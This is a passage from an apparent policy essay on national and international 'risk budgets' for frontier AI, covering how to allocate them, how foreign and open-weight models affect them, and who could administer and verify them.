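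This answers the objection for the total budget, but not for how it is divided. Under equal allocation, a model for medical research gets the same share as one that writes advertisements. Permits would give larger shares to the developers who could pay for them, who are not necessarily those doing the most good. A government could set aside part of the reserve for uses with large public benefits, but it would have to accept disputes about which uses qualify.

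#### Foreign developers and open weights

If American developers together stay within a risk budget of 1 in 10,000 and one foreign developer runs a risk of 1 in 1,000, the world's total risk is about 11 times the budget. A national budget still reduces the risk the country controls, just as safer reactors in one country are worth having even if its neighbour's are dangerous. But the case for a national budget weakens if strict limits at home shift users and researchers to the more dangerous developer. Amodei makes a similar argument against a complete pause, which he thinks could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

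Open-weight models are harder to include in a risk budget because a developer can't withdraw or repair a model that others have copied, and so can't recover the share of the budget it used. If developers release three open-weight models a year, each with a risk of 3.3 in a million, and nothing reduces that risk later, these models will use up the whole budget in ten years.

*Data Insights* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in hacking ability. A budget that covers only closed models may therefore do little more than delay some dangers by about half a year, though companies can use that time to repair software. A sensible regulator would also subtract the expected risk from foreign and open models before dividing the rest. If those models were expected to use 60 of a total budget of 100 in a million, the six developers would share 40, or 6.7 each. If foreign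 and open models alone exceeded the budget, the regulator would have to choose between stopping its own developers and admitting that the limit had failed.

### Who could hold the budget

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should set the limits, because the public bears the risk and companies profit from taking it. Companies would be a poor choice to set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's call for a slower pace came from the company that was winning the race. Companies that divided a limit among themselves would also look much like a cartel dividing a market. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

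The holder of the budget would need access to companies' private information about their models and governments' secret information about attackers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes that a coordinator for the whole sector score models, much as banking supervisors watch the financial system as well as each bank. Evaluators embedded in each company could supply the coordinator with information from inside the company. The coordinator would also need the power to reduce a developer's share of the budget and to make the developer withdraw a model that exceeded it.

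A national agency could manage a risk budget for its own developers, but only governments acting together could manage one for the world. Suppose the United States and China each took 40 in a million from a worldwide budget of 100 in a million, leaving 20 for everyone else. Each government could divide its share by a different rule, as long as the total stayed the same. But the agreement would be worth little to either country if it couldn't check the other's risk estimates, and Amodei expects verification to be one of the main difficulties of any agreement with authoritarian governments.
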